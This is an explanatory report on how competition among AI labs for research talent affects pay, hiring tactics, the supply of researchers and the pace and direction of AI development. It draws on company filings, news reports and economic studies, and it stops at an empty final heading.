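# How competition for AI research talent affects the pace and direction of AI development

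## Who competes for AI researchers, and how?

Companies, start-ups and universities compete to hire and keep the people who can design and train advanced AI systems. Frontier labs, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable of the day, make the highest offers. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Top pay jumped in the summer of 2025, when Meta began offering its rivals' staff packages that newspapers put in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers have continued to move between labs since then. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI and, within a day, the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.

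These companies are rivals, but they also invest in one another, rent from the same cloud providers and hire from the same small pool, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. They also lose researchers who leave to start their own companies. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, left to start Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Nolan reports that ByteDance, Sakana AI and Sarvam AI are taking a growing share of hires in the Asia-Pacific region.

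### The work and the people who do it

A researcher at a frontier lab looks for changes that make models more capable or cheaper to train. These may be changes to the training data, the model's structure, or the way it learns from feedback. The researcher tests each change on a small model first, then on larger ones, because many gains disappear as models grow. The team then decides which changes to include in the large training run that produces the next model. Each trial uses expensive computing power, so much of the skill is in judging which trials to skip.

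Errors at the last stage are expensive. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic warned investors in its IPO prospectus that a training run can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, with no guarantee of success. Engineers now write much less of the code themselves. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that, by the company's count, its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Claude also runs experiments and prepares training data, and engineers spend more time directing and checking that work.

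The labs don't publish how many people have led a large training run. Nolan writes only of a relatively small group with experience training and improving frontier models. The data firm Zeki Data found 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies. Most of them have presumably never led such a run, and some people who have will be missing because Zeki left out managers and executives.

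### Pay, from the postdoc to the star

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) roughly ranks four groups of researchers by annual pay. Postdoctoral researchers, who hold temporary university contracts after a doctorate, earn the least. Professors come next, and in US computer science their salaries are generally in the low six figures. Above them are mid-level researchers at frontier labs, followed by the star researchers at those labs. Epoch AI calls its numbers ballpark estimates, and its sources are weaker for the higher-paid groups: official and survey data for academics, the pay website Levels.fyi for mid-level OpenAI researchers, and news reports for the stars.

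A recruiter quoted in TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* says senior AI jobs outside the labs pay $300,000 to $650,000 a year, after AI salaries rose 35–45% over two years. The largest offers appear in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a review of the 2025 hiring season based mainly on newspaper reports.

| Who | Pay | Standing of the figure |
|---|---|---|
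| Postdoctoral researcher | About $50,000 a year | Estimate by Epoch AI from US science-agency data |
| Senior AI specialist, all industries | $300,000–650,000 a year | Recruiter's figure in TechTarget |
| Ordinary frontier-lab researcher | Around $1 million a year | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| The most sought-after few | Over $30 million a year | Estimate by Epoch AI from news reports |
| Largest packages at Meta, 2025 | Up to $300 million over four years | Press reports |
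| Anthropic's chief executive, 2025 | $17.96 million | Company filing |

Meta disputed press accounts of its offers at the time, and Epoch AI still describes the company's $100 million packages as "alleged". The largest figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a Meta package with bonuses worth $1.5 billion, then joined Meta some months later. Even the lower reported offers far exceed earlier pay. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts the top of the market in 2017 at about $500,000, while $300 million over four years comes to $75 million a year.

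Company filings are more reliable, but the value of pay in shares depends heavily on when it is measured. In June 2025 Anthropic granted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, 1,717,000 restricted stock units, which are promises of shares delivered over time. A second Financial Express article, on executive pay, gives their value as $9.26 million in the 2025 accounts and about $30.3 million at the end of that year. At the $83 price of Anthropic's listing in November 2026, the same units were worth more than $142 million. Reported offers rarely specify which kind of value they use, so one package can end up being worth several times as much to a researcher as another with the same headline figure.

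### How companies hire and keep researchers

For the most senior posts, recruiters approach candidates directly, through professional networks or LinkedIn. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drew up a list of targets and visited some of them at home. Offers usually combine salary, cash and shares. An employer may also set a short deadline, which gives the researcher less time to compare offers and their current employer less time to match the terms.

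The main obstacle to such an offer is vesting, the schedule by which promised shares become an employee's own. Anyone who resigns normally loses whatever has not yet vested, so a competitor has to make up that loss before its offer is worth anything extra. Anthropic's filing makes it possible to estimate this loss for Krishna Rao, who is its finance chief and not a researcher. On joining in 2024, Rao received options to buy 14 million shares at $1.30 each. A quarter of the options vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the following three years. At the end of 2025, about 8.2 million had not vested. With the shares at $17.66, resigning would have cost Rao roughly $134 million, which a rival would have had to pay just to leave Rao no worse off. Meta's offers in 2025 included payments of this kind, and much of the money was in cash or other liquid form, which a researcher could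 use long before a start-up's options paid anything.

Current employers respond to rival offers with retention grants, which are bonuses or extra shares for those who stay. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI paid such bonuses of up to $1.5 million and sped up vesting for new employees. Faster vesting makes a job offer more attractive because recruits own their shares sooner, but it also reduces what they forfeit by leaving a year or two later.

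A company that wants a whole team can buy the team's employer, which is called an acqui-hire. A recruiter in TechTarget describes this as a growing tactic and cites OpenAI's deal for OpenClaw, an AI agent project. In a licensing deal, the buyer instead pays to license a start-up's technology and hires its leading people at the same time. The payment compensates the start-up's investors, the start-up remains a separate company, and the parties may avoid the merger review that an outright purchase can bring. Google made such a deal with the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 and rehired its co-founder Noam Shazeer, who left for OpenAI two years later.

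Shares in a company that has not yet gone public are the remaining inducement, and in 2026 perhaps the strongest. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people left partly for such shares at OpenAI and Anthropic, and also because of cash offers from Meta and Microsoft and low morale at Google. Stock options are attractive because they let employees buy shares at a fixed price, even after the shares have risen in value. Anthropic options from 2023 and earlier had an average price of 52 cents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, so 10,000 of them yielded a gain of about $825,000 at the listing price. Across all holders, paper gains on Anthropic options were $119 billion on September 30, 2026, of which about $73 billion had vested. The company did not disclose how these gains were divided among individuals. Estimates of the number of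 new millionaires come from outside firms' models, which Reuters could not verify.

Before a company lists, its staff can sell shares only when someone arranges a sale. In May 2025, Anthropic let staff with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares, to a limit of $2 million each, as The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported. A far larger sale followed in April 2026, at $25.91 a share and about $4.66 billion in total, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Since the listing, eligible staff have been able to sell 10% of their holdings from the first day, and they may sell another 35% after the annual results. Most must then commit to each sale in advance, many of them 60 days ahead, as Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*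 explains. These rules delay the cash, but they do not tie people to the company as vesting does, because an employee who resigns keeps the shares that have already vested.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a special class of shares for employees other than the founders. These "Class E" shares carry votes on certain limited matters but no claim on profits, so they give employees influence rather than pay. In the same filing, Anthropic calls competition for qualified employees exceptionally intense, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. A company in that position has reason to worry about whom its shares attract, and Axios has reported that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero.

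Researchers also change jobs for reasons other than money. They tell Axios that they want computing power, a say in what the company builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Some fear that AI will soon do much of their work, and want to sell their expertise while companies still pay a premium for it.

### Headcount and movement between labs

The broadest public evidence on who is winning comes from Zeki Data, a British company that shared its analysis with Fortune in August 2026. Zeki compiled publicly available information on research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and similar staff at ten companies, and excluded interns and customer-facing and non-technical employees as well as managers. Nolan reports these results:

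| Lab | Annual growth in research and engineering staff | Arrivals for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | No figure | 3 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | About 12 (spring 2023), about 2 (summer 2026) |

The growth figure for Anthropic is plausible. The company's own count of all employees grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, or roughly 170% a year. Both Anthropic and OpenAI started from a much smaller base than DeepMind.

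The ratios in the last column depend on how fast a lab grows as well as how many people leave, so they don't measure loyalty. If two labs of 1,000 people each lose 100 in a year, one that grows by 150% must hire 1,600 people, a ratio of 16 to 1, while one that grows by 10% must hire 200, a ratio of 2 to 1, even though staff at both were equally likely to leave. Part of the gap between Anthropic and DeepMind must therefore reflect growth alone. The dates also don't match, since the recent DeepMind figure covers a single quarter, which had not ended when Zeki collected its data.

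Of those who left DeepMind in the preceding twelve months, 60% went to three direct competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, the steepest regional drop that Zeki recorded for any major lab.

Zeki also reports that DeepMind is losing ground in language and multimodal models, since 19.2% of leavers specialised in them, compared with 15.6% of joiners. That is a change in the mix of staff, but with two people joining for each one who leaves, DeepMind would still have gained more of these specialists than it lost. Nolan notes that public information may undercount staff. Headcounts also give a Nobel laureate's departure the same weight as a new graduate's.

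### Speed, direction or only pay

A lab that hires a leading researcher from a competitor at ten times the old salary may well speed up its own work. But if the competitor slows down by as much, the hire doesn't change the overall pace of AI development, meaning how fast the capability of the best AI systems rises. For the field to move faster, the researcher must achieve more in the new job than in the old one, the researcher must bring knowledge that the new colleagues lacked, or the high pay must draw more people into the work.

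The move may instead change the direction of AI development, meaning which problems, methods and safeguards researchers work on and whether anyone publishes the results. Jumper won the Nobel Prize for work on predicting the structure of proteins. If Jumper now works on something else at Anthropic, research effort has shifted from one problem to another, even if neither company's pace changes. A lab that loses nobody can also change direction when managers reassign staff or restrict publication to protect what their researchers know.

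A researcher who is hired away may do much the same work at the new company, with much the same result, so that the only lasting effect is to move money from shareholders to an employee. The size of the pay package is not enough to tell whether this has happened, because a company might pay $300 million for what it expects the researcher to discover or to keep a competitor from having that researcher.

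## Why do companies pay so much for so few researchers?

A researcher's pay depends on how much the work is worth to one employer and how much other employers would bid for it. In most occupations pay stays roughly in line with ability, but in a few, people who are slightly better than their colleagues earn many times more. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 how this can happen. His explanation fits AI research fairly well, but it doesn't fully account for the largest pay packages. Companies also pay for what a recruit knows, for the colleagues who may follow, and to keep the recruit away from a competitor.

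### The superstar effect

The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* recounts the puzzle Rosen started from. The leading performers in fields from comedy to classical music earned far more than those just below them, though most of the audience could barely tell them apart. In *The Economics of Superstars*, Rosen gave two conditions that together produce this gap in pay. One person's work can reach a very large market, and buyers cannot make up for lower quality with greater quantity.

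Surgeons meet only the condition about quality. Most patients would pay more than 10% extra for a surgeon who saved 10% more lives, since two worse operations can't replace a better one. But a surgeon operates on one patient at a time, which limits how much even the best can earn.

A recording has no such limit. Suppose each listener buys one recording and values the better singer's at $1.10 and the other's at $1.00, and copies cost nothing to make. Even if the weaker singer cuts the price almost to zero, the better one can still charge about 10 cents. The better singer then earns $100 from 1,000 listeners and $10 million from 100 million, while the weaker singer earns almost nothing in either case.

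Wage data are consistent with this. Epoch AI uses US labour statistics to compare high earners with the median earner in several occupations. Actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4.

As Adler (2005) points out in *Stardom and Talent*, economists disagree about how much talent a star needs. Rosen thought that stars were at least somewhat better than the people they outsold. In a rival account, stars may be no better, because audiences prefer artists whom other people already know, so a little early luck can grow into fame. This could happen in AI too, where a researcher whose name is on a well-known paper may attract offers from many labs at once.

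### Why AI research fits

In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho argues that AI research meets both conditions. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, and a handful of models serve all of them, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of them. Hiring more researchers is a poor substitute for hiring better ones because labs only have enough computing power to test a limited number of ideas.

Ho illustrates this with a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher draws useful insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they end up with the same two insights.

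Whether this is right depends on whether the skill lies in choosing experiments or in interpreting their results. If it lies in choosing experiments, extra people add little, because two very good researchers who shared the ten places would design five each and still produce two insights in total. If it lies in interpreting results, extra people could add a lot. Suppose each very good researcher has an independent one-in-five chance of learning something from any experiment. Two of them studying the same ten results would then learn from 3.6 experiments on average, more than the star does. Ho's conclusion is strongest for labs where computing power is scarce and researchers tend to think alike.

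Larger research budgets also raise the price of researchers, because the same skill is worth more when it improves more spending. If a lab spent $10 billion a year on experiments, and one researcher's judgment made them 1% more productive than the next-best candidate's would, that researcher would add about $100 million a year in value over the other candidate. With a budget of $50 million, the same 1% would be worth $500,000.

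That $100 million is the most the lab should pay for the improvement, and competition determines how much of it the researcher receives. If no other company could use the skill, an offer slightly above an ordinary salary would be enough. If a rival with a $6 billion budget would also gain 1%, the rival can bid up to $60 million, and the larger lab has to beat that. In the lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities*, Autor (2026) makes the general point that pay need not be proportional to skill when a worker's output can't be separated from the equipment they use.

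### Payroll compared with computing costs

The budgets in this illustration are realistic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $12 billion a year. A $100 million salary would be less than 1% of that annual amount. Anthropic doesn't publish the share that went to experiments, but at other AI companies, most spending on research computing goes to work other than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

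Staff cost much less than computing power at each company for which both figures are public. In the figures below, Anthropic's personnel costs come from Teknófilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado*, and its computing costs come from Tom's Hardware and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from stock-market documents that Epoch AI compiled.

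| Company and period | Staff | Computing power | Staff cost per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $3.15 billion | $8.95 billion | 35 cents |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $1.71 billion | Nearly $10 billion | About 17 cents |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $48 million | $180 million | 27 cents |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $72 million | $192 million | 38 cents |

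OpenAI has not published a comparable split. It spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, including $10.59 billion that went to Microsoft, according to leaked documents reported in Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Its stock-based pay exceeded $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*.

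The payroll figures cover all staff, including sales staff and lawyers, so they overstate what the labs spend on researchers. But Anthropic's figures also leave out the cost of its restricted stock units. The company had recorded no expense for them by June 30, 2026, because that expense begins only in the quarter when it completes its share offering. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that a listing on June 30 would have added $2.9 billion at once, with another $23.7 billion to follow over an average of about 2.1 years. Spread evenly, the $23.7 billion would add about $11 billion a year to a personnel bill of nearly $7 billion. Computing power, at about $40 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, would still cost more than twice as much as staff, but the gap would be far smaller than the 17 cents in the table suggests.

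Top researchers' pay is such a small share of a lab's total spending that the lab has little reason to limit it. If Anthropic paid 20 researchers $30 million a year each and then doubled their pay, the extra $600 million would equal about 1.5% of its yearly computing bill.

Each employee also directs more computing power than before. Rai reports that the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, first exceeded its monthly personnel expenses, excluding stock, in April 2026. The value of that use grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Ho expects star researchers' pay to rise further as research becomes managing AI agents, because one person's judgment will then guide more work. This will hold only as long as the agents can't make those judgments themselves.

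### Secrets, colleagues and competitors

A researcher hired from a competitor knows the results of expensive experiments that the new employer hasn't run. Ho treats these trade secrets as a separate reason for high pay. If three failed experiments cost the competitor $30 million each, even a recruit of average talent who can warn against repeating them may save the new lab up to $90 million. The recruit can give that warning only once, and an equally able researcher from a university couldn't give it at all. Many leading researchers also manage teams, so part of their pay is for leadership.

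A famous recruit may be valuable partly because other researchers follow. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who both contributed to Google's Gemini models, left for Anthropic on June 24, 2026, only days after the Nobel laureate John Jumper announced the same move. They may have decided independently. Still, a researcher choosing between labs could reasonably treat a Nobel laureate's choice as evidence of where the best work is being done, and a lab that expects this will pay more for the laureate.

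A company may also pay to keep a researcher from working for a competitor. Suppose two labs want the same person, whose work would earn either of them $40 million, including $30 million from customers who would leave the other lab. Each lab should bid up to $70 million, because winning brings in $40 million and avoids a loss of $30 million. If the bidding reaches $70 million, both labs end up $30 million worse off than if the researcher had left the industry.

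It is hard to establish how often this happens because labs don't explain their offers. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google has given some DeepMind researchers a special class of stock options that vest faster than usual, to stop competitors from luring them away. This pay is defensive in that Google was responding to outside offers, but it doesn't show that Google paid more than the researchers' own work was worth to the company.

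Companies bid even more for researchers because the first to finish might win a very large prize. Ho suggests that a company which automated much of human labour might make tens of trillions of dollars a year. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the prospectus effectively put Anthropic's market opportunity at $40 trillion, the estimated value of the world's knowledge work in 2025. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

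If finishing first were worth $1 trillion more than finishing second, a researcher who raised a lab's chance of winning by one hundredth of a percentage point would be worth $100 million. No lab can measure such a small change in its chances, so a lab that believes it is in a race can justify almost any offer. The premium for finishing first would shrink if several labs finished close together and had to share the market.

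### The fall in Alphabet's shares

In June 2026 investors appeared to put a much higher price on two of Google's researchers. Noam Shazeer announced his move to OpenAI on Thursday, June 18, and John Jumper announced his move to Anthropic the next day, when US markets were closed for a public holiday. On Monday shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 7%, and they were down about 5.9% when Quartz (2026) reported on the session. Alphabet lost about $250 billion in value over several days, according to The Motley Fool's *Is AI Genius John Jumper Worth $250 Billion?* (2026).

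Taken literally, that is $125 billion for each researcher, and no company has paid anything close to that for one. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in its 2024 deal with Character.AI, which covered a technology licence and the return of Shazeer and another researcher, Daniel De Freitas. If Google had thought Shazeer and Jumper were together worth $250 billion, it could have offered each of them 50 times the largest package ever reported and still saved money. Kahn doubts that they left for money, so such an offer might have failed.

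Other news also pushed the shares down. On the Sunday, the Wall Street Journal published an interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI was increasingly a commodity and that customers should rely less on the dominant providers. Alphabet had raised $141 billion in debt and equity since October, and investors were worried about its plan to spend $180–190 billion in 2026, according to the Daily Tribune's *Google shares tumble amid talents exit* (2026). The Motley Fool adds that the shares had been trading at an unusually high premium.

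Part of Alphabet's 5.9% fall may have reflected a wider market decline. Enterprise DNA mentions a 2.21% drop in the Nasdaq index in one session around that time but doesn't give a clear date. If it was the same Monday, the market's decline could account for more than a third of Alphabet's loss, although Alphabet is large enough to pull the index down itself.

Even the remainder can't be read as the value of the two researchers' work, because investors may have taken the departures as a sign of wider problems at Google. Kahn describes a company with a slow, bureaucratic culture, whose models often ranked outside the top five on public leaderboards, and argues that Jumper would have left only for a better scientific opportunity. If so, these problems predated the resignations, and keeping both researchers wouldn't have solved them. In its *Alphabet* note, the investment firm Morningstar kept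 its fair value estimate at $433 a share and called the fall a buying opportunity.

Alphabet's shares fell similarly on August 5, when Jeff Dean, long the chief architect of Google's AI strategy, left with three colleagues to found a start-up. *Alphabet shares fall 5% as AI pioneer Jeff Dean exits* (2026) reports that the shares were down 5.4% at their lowest point that day. Another such fall makes it more likely that investors respond to departures. Dean's group did not join OpenAI or Anthropic, which suggests that investors care about what Google loses, or what the loss implies about Google, as well as what its main rivals gain.

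### What pay reveals about productivity

A very high offer shows that an employer expected to be better off paying it than losing the researcher, but it is much weaker evidence of how good the researcher is. Ho points out that a 100-fold gap in pay may reflect a much smaller gap in quality, and that this matters for forecasts of AI progress. If AI systems learn to do what a top researcher does, how much more they speed up progress than systems that match an average researcher will depend on the gap in quality. Forecasters who estimate that difference from pay may greatly overestimate it.

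Pay may not even reflect which researchers are better. In a summer 2025 podcast interview, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*. Amodei had an obvious interest in keeping pay down, but two equally able people could plausibly earn very different amounts because a competitor tried to recruit only one of them. Employers also misjudge candidates, and the company that most overestimates a candidate is likely to bid the most.

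The value of research to one company can also differ from its value to society, and sometimes society gains more. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design most language models still use. Google published the design, and OpenAI and others built products on it without paying Google for the idea.

Competition between labs can have the opposite effect. In the example of the $70 million bid, the researcher creates only $10 million of new business, because the other $30 million comes from the rival's customers. Ho compares this with high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade a fraction of a second sooner, with almost no benefit to society. Likewise, if a hire raises one lab's chance of finishing first by a hundredth of a percentage point and lowers its rivals' chances by as much, the $100 million benefits only the lab, unless the public has reason to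 care which lab wins or how soon.

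## Does higher pay produce more research or only dearer research?

A lab that doubles its spending on researchers can hire many more of them by taking them from other employers, but employers as a whole can't hire more researchers until more people are trained. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that spending on researchers equals their number multiplied by their average pay, so if the number can't change, all extra spending goes into higher pay.

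### What a doubled payroll buys

In practice the number of researchers can change a little. How much it changes depends on the elasticity of supply, e, which is the percentage by which the number rises when pay rises by 1%. If e is the same at every level of pay, the number of researchers is N = A × w^e, where w is pay and A is a constant. Total payroll is then N × w = A × w^(1+e), so multiplying payroll by k multiplies pay by k^(1/(1+e)) and the number of researchers by k^(e/(1+e)).

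Suppose that 1,000 researchers earn $1 million each and that e is 0.25. If employers double their combined payroll to $2 billion, the number of researchers rises by a factor of 2^0.2, to about 1,150, and average pay rises by a factor of 2^0.8, to about $1.74 million. About $740 million of the extra $1 billion goes to the original 1,000 researchers. Employers spend an extra $6.7 million for each researcher they add.

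| Elasticity of supply | Change in researchers when payroll doubles | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | +100% |
| 0.25 | +15% | +74% |
| 1 | +41% | +41% |
| 3 | +68% | +19% |

It isn't clear which row describes AI. *Should the government stimulate enrolment in science and engineering studies?* (Noailly, Webbink and Jacobs, 2011) found no credible evidence on how strongly enrolment responds to pay, even for science and engineering degrees in general. Supply is presumably less elastic over one year than over ten, and less elastic for people who have led a large training run than for machine-learning engineers in general.

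Raising pay attracts proportionally far more researchers to a single lab than to the field as a whole, because a lab can hire from other companies. Anthropic could more than double its research and engineering staff in a year partly because other companies had already trained the people it hired. But a large employer may still have to raise pay to grow. If a lab has 100 researchers on $1 million and must pay everyone $1.05 million to attract one more, that hire costs it $6.05 million a year, so it may decide not to hire. Economists call an employer's power to hold down pay by hiring fewer people monopsony. *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?* (Lehr, 2026) estimates that monopsony in the market for inventors lowers US economic growth by 0.12 percentage points a year, and finds that the largest employers have the most power over pay. Stronger competition for staff could therefore raise both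 pay and the amount of research, provided that more people are available to hire.

### The test from federal research spending

The US government has long funded a large part of the country's research, and its research budget rises and falls for reasons, such as military policy, that have little to do with scientists' pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used these changes to measure how much of the money ends up in salaries. Goolsbee compared federal research spending with the wages that scientists and engineers reported in the Current Population Survey, a government survey of households. The data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999).

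Pay rose significantly when federal spending rose. Aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, who did much of the defence work, gained the most. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little of it, saw no such increase, so a general boom in engineering probably doesn't explain the rise. According to Romer, federal research spending rose by 11% relative to the size of the economy during the defence build-up of 1980–84, and Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. If total pay for physicists also grew by 11%, higher pay per physicist accounted for a little over half of that growth.

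Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the benefits of research subsidies may be 30–50% too high. Companies without federal money had to pay more for the same engineers, so the subsidies displaced some private research. If AI researchers are equally scarce, the pace of AI research will rise by much less than spending on researchers. Some of the highest bidders' gains will also come at the expense of employers who can no longer afford to hire.

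One reply to Goolsbee is that higher pay eventually brings in more researchers. Goolsbee accepted that subsidies may draw more people into science over time, and Noailly and colleagues cite evidence from Ryoo and Rosen that the supply of engineers responds to pay after a delay. Noailly and colleagues also question whether there was always a shortage. In the Netherlands, male university graduates in science and engineering earned about as much as economics graduates in 1985 but up to 13% less in 2002, which is hard to reconcile with a growing shortage.

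*Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2012) reports a result closer to Goolsbee's for the same country. It uses company data from 1997 to 2004 to study a Dutch tax scheme that covers part of the wages of research staff. When the share of wages covered rose by 10%, pay rose by about 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run. The effect should have faded over time if higher pay had drawn in many new researchers.

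The most direct challenge is *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, in which Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen used changes in defence budgets to study research spending across OECD countries and among French firms. They found that government-funded research led companies to spend more on their own research. Employment of research staff also rose, so higher salaries don't account for all the extra spending. But the industries in their data could hire from one another, which a whole economy can't do.

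Money can also buy things other than researchers. Romer gave this point little weight because equipment accounted for only 5–7% of spending on university research. The point is much stronger for AI, since Anthropic spent nearly three times as much on computing power as on staff in the first half of 2026. A lab that can't find more researchers can still buy more computing power so its existing researchers can run more experiments.

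Goolsbee's result probably applies better to the first years of a hiring boom than to the long run. Meta began making its large offers only in the summer of 2025, so the AI market is still in those first years.

### Where additional researchers come from

Romer estimates that a doctorate takes four to eight years after a first degree. A student who chose to study AI after reading about Meta's offers would finish around 2030 at the earliest.

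Universities may also fail to train more scientists and engineers when demand for them rises. Romer reports that the number of US undergraduate degrees in computer science was about the same in the mid-1990s as in the early 1980s, despite the arrival of the personal computer and the internet. Among white students in the US, 9% planned to major in engineering when they entered university, but only 5% of those who graduated had done so. Romer's explanation is that a university with a fixed number of staff in each department has little reason to let students crowd into the sciences. Strict grading keeps them out. In a sample of mathematics courses, 54% of students received an A or a B, compared with 85% in English.

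The number of US doctorates in natural science and engineering rose from about 12,500 in 1986 to 19,000 in 1995, and non-citizens earned roughly 4,500 of the additional 6,500. Similarly, international students earned nearly 60% of AI-related doctorates at US universities over the last decade, according to NSPC Batten (2026).

Retraining people from related fields is faster than training new researchers from scratch. Noailly and colleagues found that only about two in five Dutch science and engineering graduates worked in research and development, so employers who offer higher pay can recruit from a large pool of trained people. Physicists already know much of the mathematics, and software engineers can program. Some people from these backgrounds have risen to the top of the field, including Dario Amodei, who has a doctorate in biophysics.

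Newcomers lack experience of large training runs, though, because people can gain it only at the few labs that do them. Retraining can therefore expand the junior and middle ranks within a few years while the number of experienced leaders barely grows. It also takes researchers from other fields, as when a physicist leaves fusion research for a language-model team, so it changes the direction of research as well as the pace of AI.

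### Migration

Migration can quickly increase the number of researchers in one country, but it adds few to the world total. It speeds up the whole field only if people achieve more after they move or would not otherwise have become AI researchers.

The main recent evidence is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang. They studied researchers who had papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The sample contained 10,280 researchers, about 40% of all authors, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). Ma and Yang treat the country of a person's undergraduate degree as the country of origin.

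| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample with a first degree from there, 2025 | 13% | 57% |
| Share working there, 2022 | 46% | 27% |
| Share working there, 2025 | 34% | 41% |
| Share of home-trained researchers who stayed, 2025 | 89% | 69% |
| Net gain or loss of researchers, 2025 | +2,145 | −1,729 |

The last row appears to count everyone in the sample who had moved since their first degree, so it doesn't show how many moved during 2025. In the sample, 34% worked in the United States and 13% had studied there, a gap of about 2,150 people, which is almost exactly the reported gain. The figures do show that the United States still employs far more researchers than it educates.

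The share of researchers with Chinese first degrees who work in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. Ma and Yang attribute this to better jobs in China and to tighter US visa rules, particularly for Chinese graduate students in technical subjects. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) points out that more recent US visa limits and funding cuts may not have affected the data yet. Frontier labs also publish little of their most valuable work, so some of their leading researchers may have no recent conference papers and be missing from the sample.

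Researchers who have settled in the United States tend to stay. Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at US institutions in 2019, and 87 were still doing research in the country six years later, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). By contrast, the Hoover Institution (2026) studied researchers named on the Chinese lab DeepSeek's papers and found that most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China. That is partly a result of whom it studied, since people who stayed in America are unlikely to appear on a Chinese company's papers. More than half of DeepSeek's 356 authors had never held a post outside China, so the company did not depend on recruiting people back from abroad.

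Chinese companies are now trying to hire in California. World Journal's *這些行業年薪百萬不少見 中國公司更開「高50%」搶人才* reports that ByteDance's Seed team tries to offer candidates 50% more than their offers from OpenAI or Anthropic. Many candidates still decline because they want to work on the most advanced models or prefer the working hours at American companies. Ma told an interviewer that Chinese pay had come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels, but a recruiter for Chinese labs described the pay gap as the main obstacle.

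Where governments restrict entry, higher pay may not bring in more people. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports on a 2019 survey of 524 researchers, in which 69% of those living in the United States considered visa and immigration problems a significant impediment to AI research there. InfoCom reports that China can also stop its own citizens from leaving for months or years if they break export controls in ways that threaten the country's industrial or technological security.

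BCG (2025) estimated that the US AI workforce, which includes many people who do no research, gained a net 32,000 foreign workers over three years. That is about 7% of the workforce, or a little over 2% a year. Even if researchers arrived at the same rate, migration could meet only a small part of the demand from labs that double their staff in a year.

### Do researchers end up where they are most useful?

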